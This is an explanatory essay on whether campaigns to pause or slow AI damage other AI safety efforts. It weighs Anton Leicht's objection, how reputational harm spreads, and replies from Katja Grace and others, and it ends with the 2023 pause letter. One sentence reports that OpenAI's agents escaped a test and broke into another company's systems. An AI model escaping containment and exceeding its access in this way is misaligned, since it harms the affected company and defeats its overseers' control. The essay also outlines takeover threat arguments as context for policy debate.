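# Well-poisoning in AI safety advocacy: can calls to slow AI damage other safety efforts?

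## What does "poisoning the well" mean in AI safety advocacy?

In AI safety advocacy, "poisoning the well" is an informal name for a side effect of campaigning in which one group asks for something an audience finds absurd, and the audience then won't listen to other groups that want something else. Suppose a campaign group asks a legislator to back a halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The legislator thinks the idea is ridiculous. A month later, a second group asks for a meeting about a much smaller proposal, a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. The legislator sees "AI safety" in the email, remembers the first group, and declines.

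That case is invented, but half of it has a close real parallel. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, which frontier AI depends on. Within hours, moderate Democrats were calling the idea "idiocy" and "China First", the AI policy writer Anton Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue*. Those remarks show dislike of the plan, but they don't show anyone turning away a group with a milder request, which is the half of the story the objection depends on.

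Logicians use the phrase differently, to mean discrediting a speaker before he speaks. In 1864 the theologian John Henry Newman accused an opponent, Charles Kingsley, of deliberately trying to "poison by anticipation the public mind" against him. Campaigners for a halt to AI don't intend to discredit other people who work on AI risk, and the people who suffer are at least roughly on the campaigners' side.

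Even within the AI debate, people use the phrase differently. The forum post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* blames the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, for poisoning the well by not calling for a halt. It argues that the public mostly hears about extinction from executives who conspicuously fail to say "shut it down", and that this makes people suspicious.

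Critics of pause campaigns use "well-poisoning" to mean harm that one group's advocacy does to the reputation of other groups' efforts, and so to their chances of success. It is one kind of reputational spillover, which is any change, good or bad, in how an audience sees one group because of what another group says or does. The neutral term is useful because one group's advocacy could also help another. Our legislator might have been relieved to meet the second group because its request sounded so sensible after the first group's.

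Worrying about one's own credibility is also different from well-poisoning, in which the damage must spread from one group to another. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who want AI development to stop, describe insiders who privately agree with them but keep quiet because they think that if they endorse an infeasible policy, "people will take me less seriously on the feasible stuff".

### What the advocates fear, and what they ask for

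The central fear is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a hostile critique, gives a serviceable outline of the argument. On this account, more intelligent beings can outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans did mastodons, and computers are on course to outthink humans in every domain. Such a system would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it. Those goals would not match human values by default, and a system with the wrong goals could eliminate humanity while pursuing them. Many advocates also worry that people will deliberately misuse AI.

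The proposed remedies differ greatly in how burdensome they would be. Transparency rules, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers are among the least burdensome, and Leicht favours them as a first step, followed by a market in independent audits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* goes further, urging governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to pause development. According to Landau-Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to start the discussion, has a plan to halt AI development indefinitely, until biotechnology has produced researchers far cleverer than anyone now alive.

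Slowing AI means any measure meant to reduce the pace of advanced AI development, from required safety checks to a pause or a ban. Katja Grace's definition in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is about as broad. Miles Brundage, in a comment on her essay, would count only measures that reduce the rate at which AI capabilities improve, regardless of how companies deploy them. Under the broad definition, a law requiring a safety test before a company could train a larger model would also slow AI. A fair number of respected people are therefore already asking for some kind of slowdown, which makes it hard to sort the field into two camps.

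Sorting people by how much they ask for is more useful. Moderates ask for undemanding or gradual measures, while radicals ask for demanding or sweeping ones. Some radicals dispute the label. A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's essay, for example, thought a full stop was "the most reasonable, moderate" position, given the stakes.

Radical demands are also different from radical tactics. A radical demand asks for a policy far from the present one, such as an international halt, however politely people make it. In the forum thread *Maxime Fournes’s Shortform*, the campaigner Maxime Fournes proposes that supporters ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, with a Nobel Peace Prize as an incentive. The request is civil but very ambitious. A radical tactic is a disruptive, illegal or violent way of pressing any demand, even a modest one. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked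 major roads to get homes insulated. PauseAI, by contrast, does not let its members do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

Audiences may well conflate violence or disruptive protest with polite calls to slow AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack and, a few lines later, protesters asking only that company chiefs commit to a pause if everyone else does too. But how people react to a blocked road or an assault is poor evidence of how they react to a polite request for a treaty.

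AI safety groups also differ in method. For most of its history, the field played an inside game, seeking change through access to decision-makers. Its people took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. The outside game is public pressure on those decision-makers, and more recently it has included street protests and hunger strikes, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Outside campaigners often hope to move the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing respectability, while inside players mostly have to work within it.

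The allied causes are the efforts that a campaign to slow AI could help or harm: technical safety research, modest AI laws, and work on bias, jobs or privacy. The term "allied" is loose in some cases, since people who work on bias may not consider pause campaigners allies.

### The objection in four premises

Leicht gives the fullest statement of the objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He objected to building a mass movement, whatever policy it settled on. He expected it to hurt expert groups by associating them with "perceived crackpot protesters", and to make the public's existing support for AI rules look like astroturfing, which is organised and funded campaigning presented as spontaneous public feeling.

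Leicht also considers the possibility that radicals make moderates look good. This is usually called the radical flank effect, a term that covers both helpful and harmful effects of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. Leicht grants that radicals can help where audiences see the moderates as clearly distinct from them. He doubts that audiences would see them that way in AI safety, where the same people may fund both.

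Applied to a plan to slow AI, the objection comes down to this:

1. The plan is unlikely to succeed.
2. An audience that matters will dislike it.
3. The dislike will spread to other efforts.
4. What those efforts lose outweighs what the plan could gain.

The critic therefore concludes that advocates should drop the plan. That conclusion depends on all four claims. Each is a prediction or a judgement about what people will do, and can be wrong independently of the others.

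If the plan had good prospects, losing a few meetings about incident reporting would matter little. Leicht is pessimistic because the coalition draws on the populist wings of both parties, and ideas that begin there rarely get sixty votes in the Senate. PauseAI's supporters dispute such pessimism in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, calling "a pause is impossible" a self-fulfilling belief and a major reason why no one tries. This seems right about sympathisers who stay at home because they expect to lose, but it doesn't apply to a senator who thinks the plan is bad.

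If no important audience minded the plan, it would fail without harming allied causes. The important audiences are those with a say over laws, grants or research, and mockery from anyone else does these causes little harm.

The third premise is the one I would expect most people to skip over, so to speak, because it feels like common sense.

A legislator can think a halt is absurd and still think incident reports are sensible. Some evidence suggests, however, that outsiders lump pause advocates together with other AI safety organisations. Landau-Taylor lists PauseAI alongside the Center for AI Safety, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the forum discussion *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a reader objected that most policy organisations are not working towards a pause and want measures such as transparency and more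 safety research. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* likewise tied a state bill to a movement that had "pushed to pause AI research". But both pieces come from writers already hostile to the field, and neither shows a legislator who changed his mind because of the association.

Leicht himself gives a reason to doubt the third premise. In his piece on the moratorium bill, he predicts that lawmakers will condemn the bill as an easy way to show that their own proposals are not anti-technology. He counts this against the pause campaigners, but a politician looking for a respectable alternative would help the group that wants incident reporting.

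The fourth premise is a comparison, so even a true story about lost meetings does not settle it. A campaign may also achieve something useful without reaching its stated aim. A PauseAI organiser argued in the same forum discussion that a treaty would first require a public that understands AI and feels able to act, and that such a public would be worth having with or without a treaty. Imagined futures don't help much with the comparison. In *Richard Ngo’s Shortform*, a reader who accepted that public advocacy has downside risks pointed out that the scenarios offered would be just as persuasive with the optimism and pessimism swapped.

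A low chance of success does not by itself show that a call to slow AI is harmful. Most ambitious research projects probably fail too, and one project's failure does not usually make another laboratory lose its grant. People easily go from "it will never happen" to "it is harmful to ask", but that conclusion requires the other three premises.

### Other objections that get mixed in

Some critics think that a successful campaign to slow AI would do harm. Leicht argues that if the United States paused alone, computing power, money and talent would regroup elsewhere, beyond the reach of democracies. Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are in decline, so a delay could mean that powerful AI arrives when they are less competent. Well-poisoning, by contrast, is mostly a concern about the harm a campaign could do if it failed. Leicht has both concerns, but either could be right without the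 other.

Others say that slowing AI would not work, an objection that doesn't involve anyone's reputation. If they mean that governments will never adopt the policy, they are restating the first premise. If they mean that developers would get around it even if governments adopted it, perhaps by moving to a country outside the treaty, they are criticizing the policy's design.

The remaining objection is that warnings about AI also advertise its power. Some people who become convinced that AI could end the world will decide that they had better own it. Landau-Taylor thinks this has already happened. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says that he raised this danger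 with leaders of the movement in 2013, and that they found it entirely plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh it. He expects that Washington, once convinced, will likewise fund AI development for military purposes.

Some people who favour a pause share this worry. They expect the warning to lead some governments to decide not to build and others to decide to build first. Those that build would have far more power to do damage than any start-up had. Someone can want a pause and still think that campaigning for one has at most an even chance of doing good.

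The historical case shows that the warnings and the companies grew up in the same circles, but it cannot show that nobody would have founded such companies without the warnings. On governments, some people reply that the race has already begun, so extra attention adds little. Those who worry about attention answer that it can still grow and make things worse. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay argued that a government that came to care about both AI safety and AI capabilities could multiply spending on safety far more easily, because by his figures the world spends about $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. That may be so, but it assumes that the government would want to spend on safety, and Landau-Taylor's complaint is that it will mouth platitudes about safety while building AI.

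The advertising objection and well-poisoning mostly require opposite reactions from the audience. A legislator who thinks the danger is science fiction may shun everyone who mentions it, but has no reason to start a crash AI programme. A defence ministry that believes the warning might start one. A politician can also have both reactions, accepting everything said about AI's power and finding a halt absurd for exactly that reason, because China would not stop. The advertising objection applies to moderates as much as to radicals, since a group that wants incident reports has to explain to the legislator why AI incidents could be so serious, which also advertises the technology.

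## How could one campaign's reputation damage another's?

Dislike of one campaign could spread to other groups in several ways, and evidence for one may not apply to the others. Most of them appear in Anton Leicht's essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, much of which is about how politicians and their staff decide whom to take seriously. Leicht used to work in German politics and lobbying, according to his Roots of Progress profile.

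### Guilt by association

An audience may judge one group by another because the two share a label, staff or funders. Leicht thinks a shared label could be enough. Few people know the history of AI safety or its internal disagreements, so a movement's protests would be most of what everyone else knew about the field. He gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor whose downfall hurt AI safety's reputation, and adds that protests tend to get more coverage than that story did. That is hard to believe, because the collapse of Bankman-Fried's huge cryptocurrency exchange was major news, although presumably little of the coverage was about AI.

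People could link two campaigns by mistake or because the campaigns share a funder. A legislator who knows little about the field may confuse two groups, which a good introduction could fix. An official who checks who funds the groups may correctly find that one foundation pays for both. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch AI safety funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its major funders. Only separate funding would help with such officials, and Leicht urges funders to stay well away from movement-building.

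If a campaign harms other groups by association, groups that share its label or funder should lose meetings, grants or allies after it, while similar groups without the connection keep theirs. Effective altruism offers a partial test. This philanthropic movement tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. In September 2026, after repeated warnings from inside AI companies and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, the Trump administration attacked the whole movement. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a White House memo accusing it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer objected that the anger was about AI, but the movement also includes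 charities that fight global poverty. So hostility did spread between groups that share a label. Yet the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told reporters that the movement was "on an up", and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York.

Denying a connection to another group does little to stop people from making it. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) still describes his circle as entwined with it, partly because his sister married one of its leading figures. PauseAI has a similar problem with PauseAI US, a separate organisation with different leaders. When *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026) pointed out that the two groups are separate, a commenter replied that only a new name would stop each from inheriting the other's reputation.

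Critics can make such connections without a pause campaign, however. In September 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* described the head of RAND, a large research institute, as a leader of effective altruism, and quoted a former defence official who attributed an "AI-doomerism worldview" to him. Its main evidence was a 2017 speech in which he encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs. RAND rejected the description. Efforts to influence policy from inside institutions attracted this attack, so a critic of street campaigns has to show that those campaigns make such attacks more frequent or more damaging.

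### Ammunition for opponents

Opponents of AI regulation can quote the most extreme person they can find and attribute the view to everyone who wants rules. Leicht expects a movement to provide plenty of material, since public campaigning involves awkward allies and overheated statements. This can work on people who don't follow AI, because the opponent supplies the quotation, as long as they trust the opponent's choice or don't check it. If this were happening, attacks on modest bills would quote pause campaigners, and undecided legislators would repeat the quotations.

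Opponents can tie one group to another's campaign with little evidence. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, accuses effective altruists of orchestrating calls for a slowdown. The accused include METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that had investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. As evidence against them, the article cites funders, former jobs, old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and a researcher's ex-girlfriend. Those connections would have existed even if pause campaigners had shown more restraint.

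Opponents may even write the extreme statements themselves. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, a campaign group on the industry's side. The account had answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, careful campaigning would give opponents fewer statements to quote but might not prevent the worst ones. PauseAI promises message discipline and a public break with anyone who advocates violence. Both should help, but mainly with listeners who check.

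### Public concern that looks bought

Leicht's most original argument is that organising by safety groups could make the popular support that AI rules already have look manufactured. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from making their own AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Steve Bannon, a conservative broadcaster, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channelled popular opposition to it. Leicht thinks this worked because politicians believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have pointed to the organisers and dismissed the phone calls opposing it. In a footnote, he says the only reason this didn't happen was that PauseAI contributed so little compared with Bannon.

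Leicht imagines the vote going the other way, so the actual vote can't confirm his account. It does fit his claim that feeling carries weight when it appears genuine. But Bannon's push also had a leader, a broadcaster with a large audience, and that didn't seem to bother anyone.

Campaigners tell Leicht that a vote counts the same whoever persuaded the voter. He answers that a legislator doesn't much care about the votes of 5,000 campaigners. She treats them as a sample of a far larger public that feels the same way, and they are a poor sample if an organisation has recruited and placed them. His answer is a good one where letters and calls are a legislator's best evidence, but polls weaken it. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI. Shor also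 found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. A legislator could therefore learn from polls that people agree with the campaigners, but still need the phone calls to judge whether anyone will vote on the issue.

If the suspicion takes hold, legislators will probably discount constituents' letters, and partners will probably leave coalitions when they learn who funds them. Partners have already left one coalition for this reason, though the funder was an AI company. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* describes a child-safety coalition that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded. At least two organisations withdrew their support once they found out. They were upset by the concealment, so openness about funding should prevent much of the damage. Safety groups don't always disclose their funding. Transformer's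 *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026) calculates that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to election committees.

Some critics object more to a campaign's methods than to its demands. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but concern about organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. A critic with this view might object more to a campaign that tested twenty slogans before making a mild demand than to one that bluntly asked for a halt.

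### Partisan sorting

Partisan sorting begins when one party's politicians adopt a cause and the other party's politicians reject it because of who supports it. It requires an audience that takes its cues from party leaders. Opinion in the two parties should then diverge, and modest bills with sponsors from both parties should lose their sponsors from one party. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become partisan in this way in the United States and that his movement had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

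By August 2026 AI safety had not split neatly along party lines. In *Trump faces bipartisan criticism over AI response after hacking incidents*, Rozen and Alper (2026) found Bannon and Democrats such as Senator Ron Wyden making much the same complaint, that the White House was too close to the AI companies to regulate them. There were signs of a split by the autumn, when, according to Zvi, most of the lawmakers who hurried to meet safety advocates were Democrats. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". If Republicans follow him, campaigners will have contributed to the split, but so will Trump and the AI company staff whose warnings he was answering.

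Giving each party messengers it trusts can help prevent partisan sorting, but it can also give opponents a new reason to allege astroturfing. In April 2026, Humans First, a group that wants AI regulation, announced that it would work only with conservatives, under a veteran Republican activist, while its progressive staff left to start their own organisation. The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, took this as a confession that the group had never been bipartisan or grassroots. It noted that the founders had worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had received over $12 million from a foundation backed by a major Democratic donor.

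### Outdated demands and other people's grievances

A movement can also do damage by continuing to demand something that no longer makes sense. Leicht imagines a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a count of the calculations used to train a model. He says either demand would be unworkable today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths fell. No similar count shows whether the risk of extinction is falling, so it is hard to persuade supporters that changing the demand is progress rather than betrayal.

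This hurts other groups if politicians treat the movement as the authority on what AI safety advocates want. A legislator might then refuse a better proposal because the movement is still asking for the old one, or pass something popular that does little about the danger and consider the matter closed. Leaders with the authority to change the demand would help. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument" that PauseAI would exchange for a better one, but they also say that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies, which is close to Leicht's point. A commenter on Leicht's essay thought he had the politics backwards, because populist movements often thrive on changing demands. The Brexit coalition, for instance, had regrouped around the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter added that this was usually bad for policy.

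People with other grievances may also take over a campaign to slow AI. An organiser for PauseAI in Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with general opponents of AI would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor grasp of the problem, and mentioned data centres' use of water. PauseAI's central organisation licenses its name to chapters and can withdraw it from any that drift. That may keep chapters in line, but it doesn't control who marches beside them. Such a takeover becomes well-poisoning when a legislator concludes from a march that "AI safety" means opposition to data centres, and treats a proposal for incident reporting as part of that opposition.

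In *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a supporter of a pause replies that an anti-AI movement is coming whether Leicht likes it or not, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht agreed that the movement was coming but doubted that they could steer it. He thought safety advocates could be strong enough to tie their own cause to the movement but too weak to get the international part of a pause into law. His critics found this an oddly precise amount of power to worry about. The worry seems reasonable, because making a slogan famous is usually easier than controlling the text of a bill, and many movements have done the first without the second.

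### Warnings with a date

A warning that includes a date can be publicly proved wrong. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Obsolete, his message got over 100 million views in a day. If no such catastrophe has happened by 2031, opponents will be able to quote him to discredit other warnings about AI.

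Coxon wrote "could", so survival would not prove him wrong. The damage depends on listeners remembering the date without that qualifier and holding the failure against people who never gave a date. Legislators would then cite the missed deadline when they reject later, more modest requests. This is conjecture, since the decade has not ended. Speakers can protect themselves by giving probabilities and ranges, and a group that wants incident reporting can cite incidents that have already happened. But a warning without a date gives legislators no particular reason to act this year.

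### Leicht's alternative, and the replies

*Press Play To Continue*, by Leicht, argues that moderates can benefit from radicals only if they want a gentler version of what the radicals want, and that looking clearly separate from them is not enough. Leicht says nobody in Congress wants such a version. A moderate who did borrow from the pause campaign would probably adopt its worries about jobs, which are popular, and drop its worries about extinction.

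Leicht recommends narrow groups instead of a broad movement, with each group speaking for a specific constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by campaigning for laws against AI-generated child abuse material. A group like that has a clear purpose and is harder to capture. He argues that it also suffers less from association because outsiders don't recognise it as primarily a safety group.

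The Stanford Review recognised Encode anyway. It traced the group's money to donors close to effective altruism and noted its help with an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. This isn't a clean test of Leicht's remedy, since Encode had by then supported a call to slow AI. But the less a narrow group looks like part of AI safety, the worse it will look when someone publishes a list of its funders. Leicht's remedy can therefore increase the risk of an astroturfing charge even as it protects against guilt by association, unless the group names its donors from the start.

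The angriest reply to Leicht came from a commenter who makes videos about AI risk. He asked what right a few experts had to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children, and he asked for one example of a mass movement that had succeeded without the masses and their simple messages. Leicht answered that he objected to organisations building and incubating public involvement, not to people getting involved. He added that if the public cared as much as the commenter believed, organisations would not need to build that involvement.

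Leicht's argument assumes that public concern reaches politicians by itself. Da Rui and Fournes think it doesn't, because an industry with a lot at stake organises easily and a worried public does not. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer recalled a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever mentioned AI, at a time when polls showed most people were worried about it. On this view, organising is how public opinion ordinarily becomes visible, and Leicht is treating it as a way of faking that opinion. The comparison with the child-safety coalition suggests that each side can be right, depending on whether the organisers say who they are.

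Others think staying out is also risky. Transformer suggests that a violent attack in 2026 may have been a foreseeable result of alarming people before building a broad coalition that could direct their anger into politics. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges advocates to engage with popular worries about data centres without constantly correcting them, because people take the corrections as contempt.

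Some evidence also suggests that campaigning has helped. Leicht had cited the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a sign of the crude messages to come. According to Zvi, the book convinced Representative Greg Casar that AI could threaten human existence, and when Soares went to see one lawmaker in Washington a year after its publication, about six dropped in with questions. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, observed that a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had gathered far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. This reflects badly on PauseAI's own reputation, but it also means that many signatories could tell the two groups apart even when both were asking for nearly the same thing.

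### Four steps from a campaign to the damage

Each of these routes harms the other group only if someone notices the campaign, links it to that group, thinks worse of the group as a result, and has power over whether it succeeds. People are more likely to notice the campaign when an opponent has a good quotation to use, and a shared funder makes the two easier to link.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a group wants a law on incident reporting, and a pause campaign holds a large protest. Take an ordinary legislator:

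| Step | Ordinary legislator | Official who tracks funders |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the protest | 50% | 95% |
| Links it to the group, having noticed | 40% | 95% |
| Thinks worse of the group, having made the link | 30% | 30% |
| Can decide the group's success, having turned against it | 20% | 90% |
| All four | about 1% | about 24% |

Each step sounds fairly likely for the legislator, but the chance that all of them happen is 1.2%. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one describes people who have already passed the previous steps. Legislators who follow AI closely are more likely both to notice the protest and to know who funds whom, so multiplying averages for the whole legislature would underestimate the danger.

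Small chances also add up. If the group depended on a hundred such legislators, and each had an independent 1.2% chance of harming it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%. Losing one legislator's vote would matter only on a bill where the group had no votes to spare.

The official in the right-hand column is the kind of person Leicht has in mind. He is no quicker to take offence than the legislator, but he was already watching and knew about the shared funder, and he can block the law more or less alone. This makes him about twenty times as dangerous to the group as an ordinary legislator.

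But the 30% figure applies only if he still had an open mind. If he had already stopped listening to anyone with that funder's money, the protest could hardly lower his opinion of them further. With 5% instead of 30%, his total falls to about 4%. The officials who most readily link the groups may also be the ones who had already dismissed them all, in which case a campaign to slow AI can do little extra harm with those officials.

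## Did calls to slow AI turn AI researchers against safety work?

The people who first worried about well-poisoning were thinking more of AI researchers than of politicians. Researchers build the systems that advocates fear, and safety groups have to recruit from them. If a campaign convinced researchers that "safety" meant closing down their field, safety groups could lose recruits, friends inside AI companies and access to the newest models. Several people predicted this before there had been a large public call to slow AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, organised one in March 2023, so their predictions can be compared with what researchers did next.

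### What people expected

Most of the argument appeared in an early exchange on an effective altruist forum. One participant predicted that trying to slow AI research would antagonise most AI researchers and delay very little, and recommended making allies of them instead. Another argued that researchers had far more power than safety supporters, and that their opinions of safety ranged from thinking it stupid but harmless to thinking it important but continuing their research anyway. Once researchers heard that safety supporters wanted to stop them, this participant expected, those who thought safety was stupid would no longer see it as harmless, and those who thought it important would feel attacked and withdraw their support. The participant compared the advocates to people who publicly call for the overthrow of a dictatorship they live under and end up in a gulag.

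A third participant objected to the mention of the gulag, since some researchers' families may have fled the Soviet Union, but agreed that slowing AI was a bad bet. Nobody knew whether slower AI would be safer. If there is a 60% chance that it would be, and a 40% chance that it would do equal harm, the expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of what it would be if slower AI were certainly safer. AI research was also vastly larger than safety research, so the same effort would change safety research by a much larger proportion. The participant concluded that safety work looked at least hundreds of times more effective than trying to change the pace of AI, and that it would be foolish to put it at risk.

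A critic answered that the size of AI research could make slowing it more attractive. Persuading a $10 billion field to do 1% less would remove $100 million of research, while multiplying a $1 million safety field by ten would add $9 million. The reply was that research has diminishing returns, so the first few million dollars achieve much more than the last hundred million. That favours safety work if the two efforts are equally hard, but nobody had shown that they are. The forecast about researchers' feelings doesn't depend on these figures.

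The best-known version of this forecast is Scott Alexander's, published in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compared AI to a world where oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties as members of one happy "fossil fuel community". People worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He thought that if safety advocates started fighting the companies, those teams might lose their funding and their access to the latest models. The companies might also lose interest in voluntary measures, such as the common policy on publishing dangerous results that one group was then trying to get them to accept.

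Alexander was also thinking of students, academics and open-source programmers, who were mostly neutral or mildly friendly towards safety. He feared they would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life".

People soon began citing Alexander as an authority against slowing AI, and he asked them to stop. In later notes, archived under the essay's title, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he explained that he had been describing the state of the debate and was "not against" slowing AI. He had wanted to get past essays that asked why nobody was trying to slow AI, but he complained that people now wrote the same essays and added that it must be because he was against it.

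Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a harsher forecast in a passage Grace quotes. He expected attempts to slow AI by regulation to fail, because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempts would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was more worried about what campaigning would do to the safety community itself. He hoped for a future in which safety people know more about the latest AI systems than anyone else, so that the brightest young researchers keep coming to them to discuss those systems, and plenty of competent people are ready to help when the public demands regulation. He worried that AI safety could instead come to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but driving away many of the most competent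 researchers. Its members might start to obstruct useful safety research because it could also help AI companies. Ngo compared this with environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

Ngo would also have preferred slower AI progress, and he asked campaigners to take care with their culture rather than to stop campaigning. He admitted that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy. But he thought safety research was harder to speed up with money because its progress is harder to measure, so losing talented people would harm it more.

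Some of his evidence was about personal insults. Someone in AI safety circles had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler". The co-founder of an AI start-up complained that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor", although another member of the movement promptly told him that his critic did not speak for it. Insults like these could turn a researcher against safety work faster than a treaty proposal, but campaigners can ask for a treaty without insulting anyone.

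### Grace's replies

Katja Grace responded to this line of thought in December 2022, in the essay cited earlier for its definition of slowing AI. She thinks that asking for caution is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, because they don't want to destroy the world either, and many of them already think that AI might. She says the median researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that the field would cause human extinction.

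This reply is persuasive if researchers share the fear and would be glad if someone made all their competitors slow down at once, but it is weak for those who accept a 5% risk for the sake of curing diseases, or who think the danger is real but a pause would be useless. People who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do, sometimes more bitterly than strangers would.

Grace also objects to the word "defecting", which some people in the field used for campaigning against their friends in AI companies. She argues that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful doesn't betray them. She thinks advocates who fear retaliation should instead say "we might get punished". Her ethical argument seems right, but Byrnes had predicted retaliation, and he could accept her wording without changing his forecast.

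She does argue that advocates who keep describing a request for caution as a betrayal may teach researchers to take it as one. If you call it "cheating on my partner" every time you see your friends, your partner may reasonably start to mind. Such wording could matter among researchers who read safety forums, but most AI researchers have presumably never seen a request for caution described that way.

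Grace asks why someone outside the safety community couldn't call for a slowdown, if researchers would resent the request coming from within it. Plenty of other people have a stake in AI. Researchers would then have no grounds for blaming safety groups, but some might blame them anyway if they see every call for caution as the work of one movement.

Some of Grace's examples of restraint suggest that researchers would be the best messengers, because the scientists involved would have been hard to dismiss as Luddites. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then drew up guidelines for the field. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged to keep nuclear results out of the journals to avoid helping Germany.

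Grace's firmest view is that people judge slowing AI by a stricter standard than technical research. In her view, they would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss coordination between countries as too ambitious. This is a fair objection to anyone who rejects a slowdown merely because it would be difficult. But other researchers have no reason to resent a failed attempt to design a safe AI system, since it doesn't interfere with their work, while an attempt to restrict their work may annoy them whether it fails or succeeds.

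### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). The pause would not have affected most AI companies and researchers, since only a few companies were developing models that powerful. Even so, reactions ranged from enthusiastic support to intense disagreement. People argued about whether a pause was possible or a good idea, and whether the letter focused on the right dangers. Some AI ethics researchers objected strongly that it did not.

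The institute had approached researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published the letter, and hundreds of them had signed. So the people making the request included some of the AI researchers it was expected to antagonise.

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why the signatories had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 through interviews and the rest by filling in a form. The students' course paper was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees checked how it represented them.

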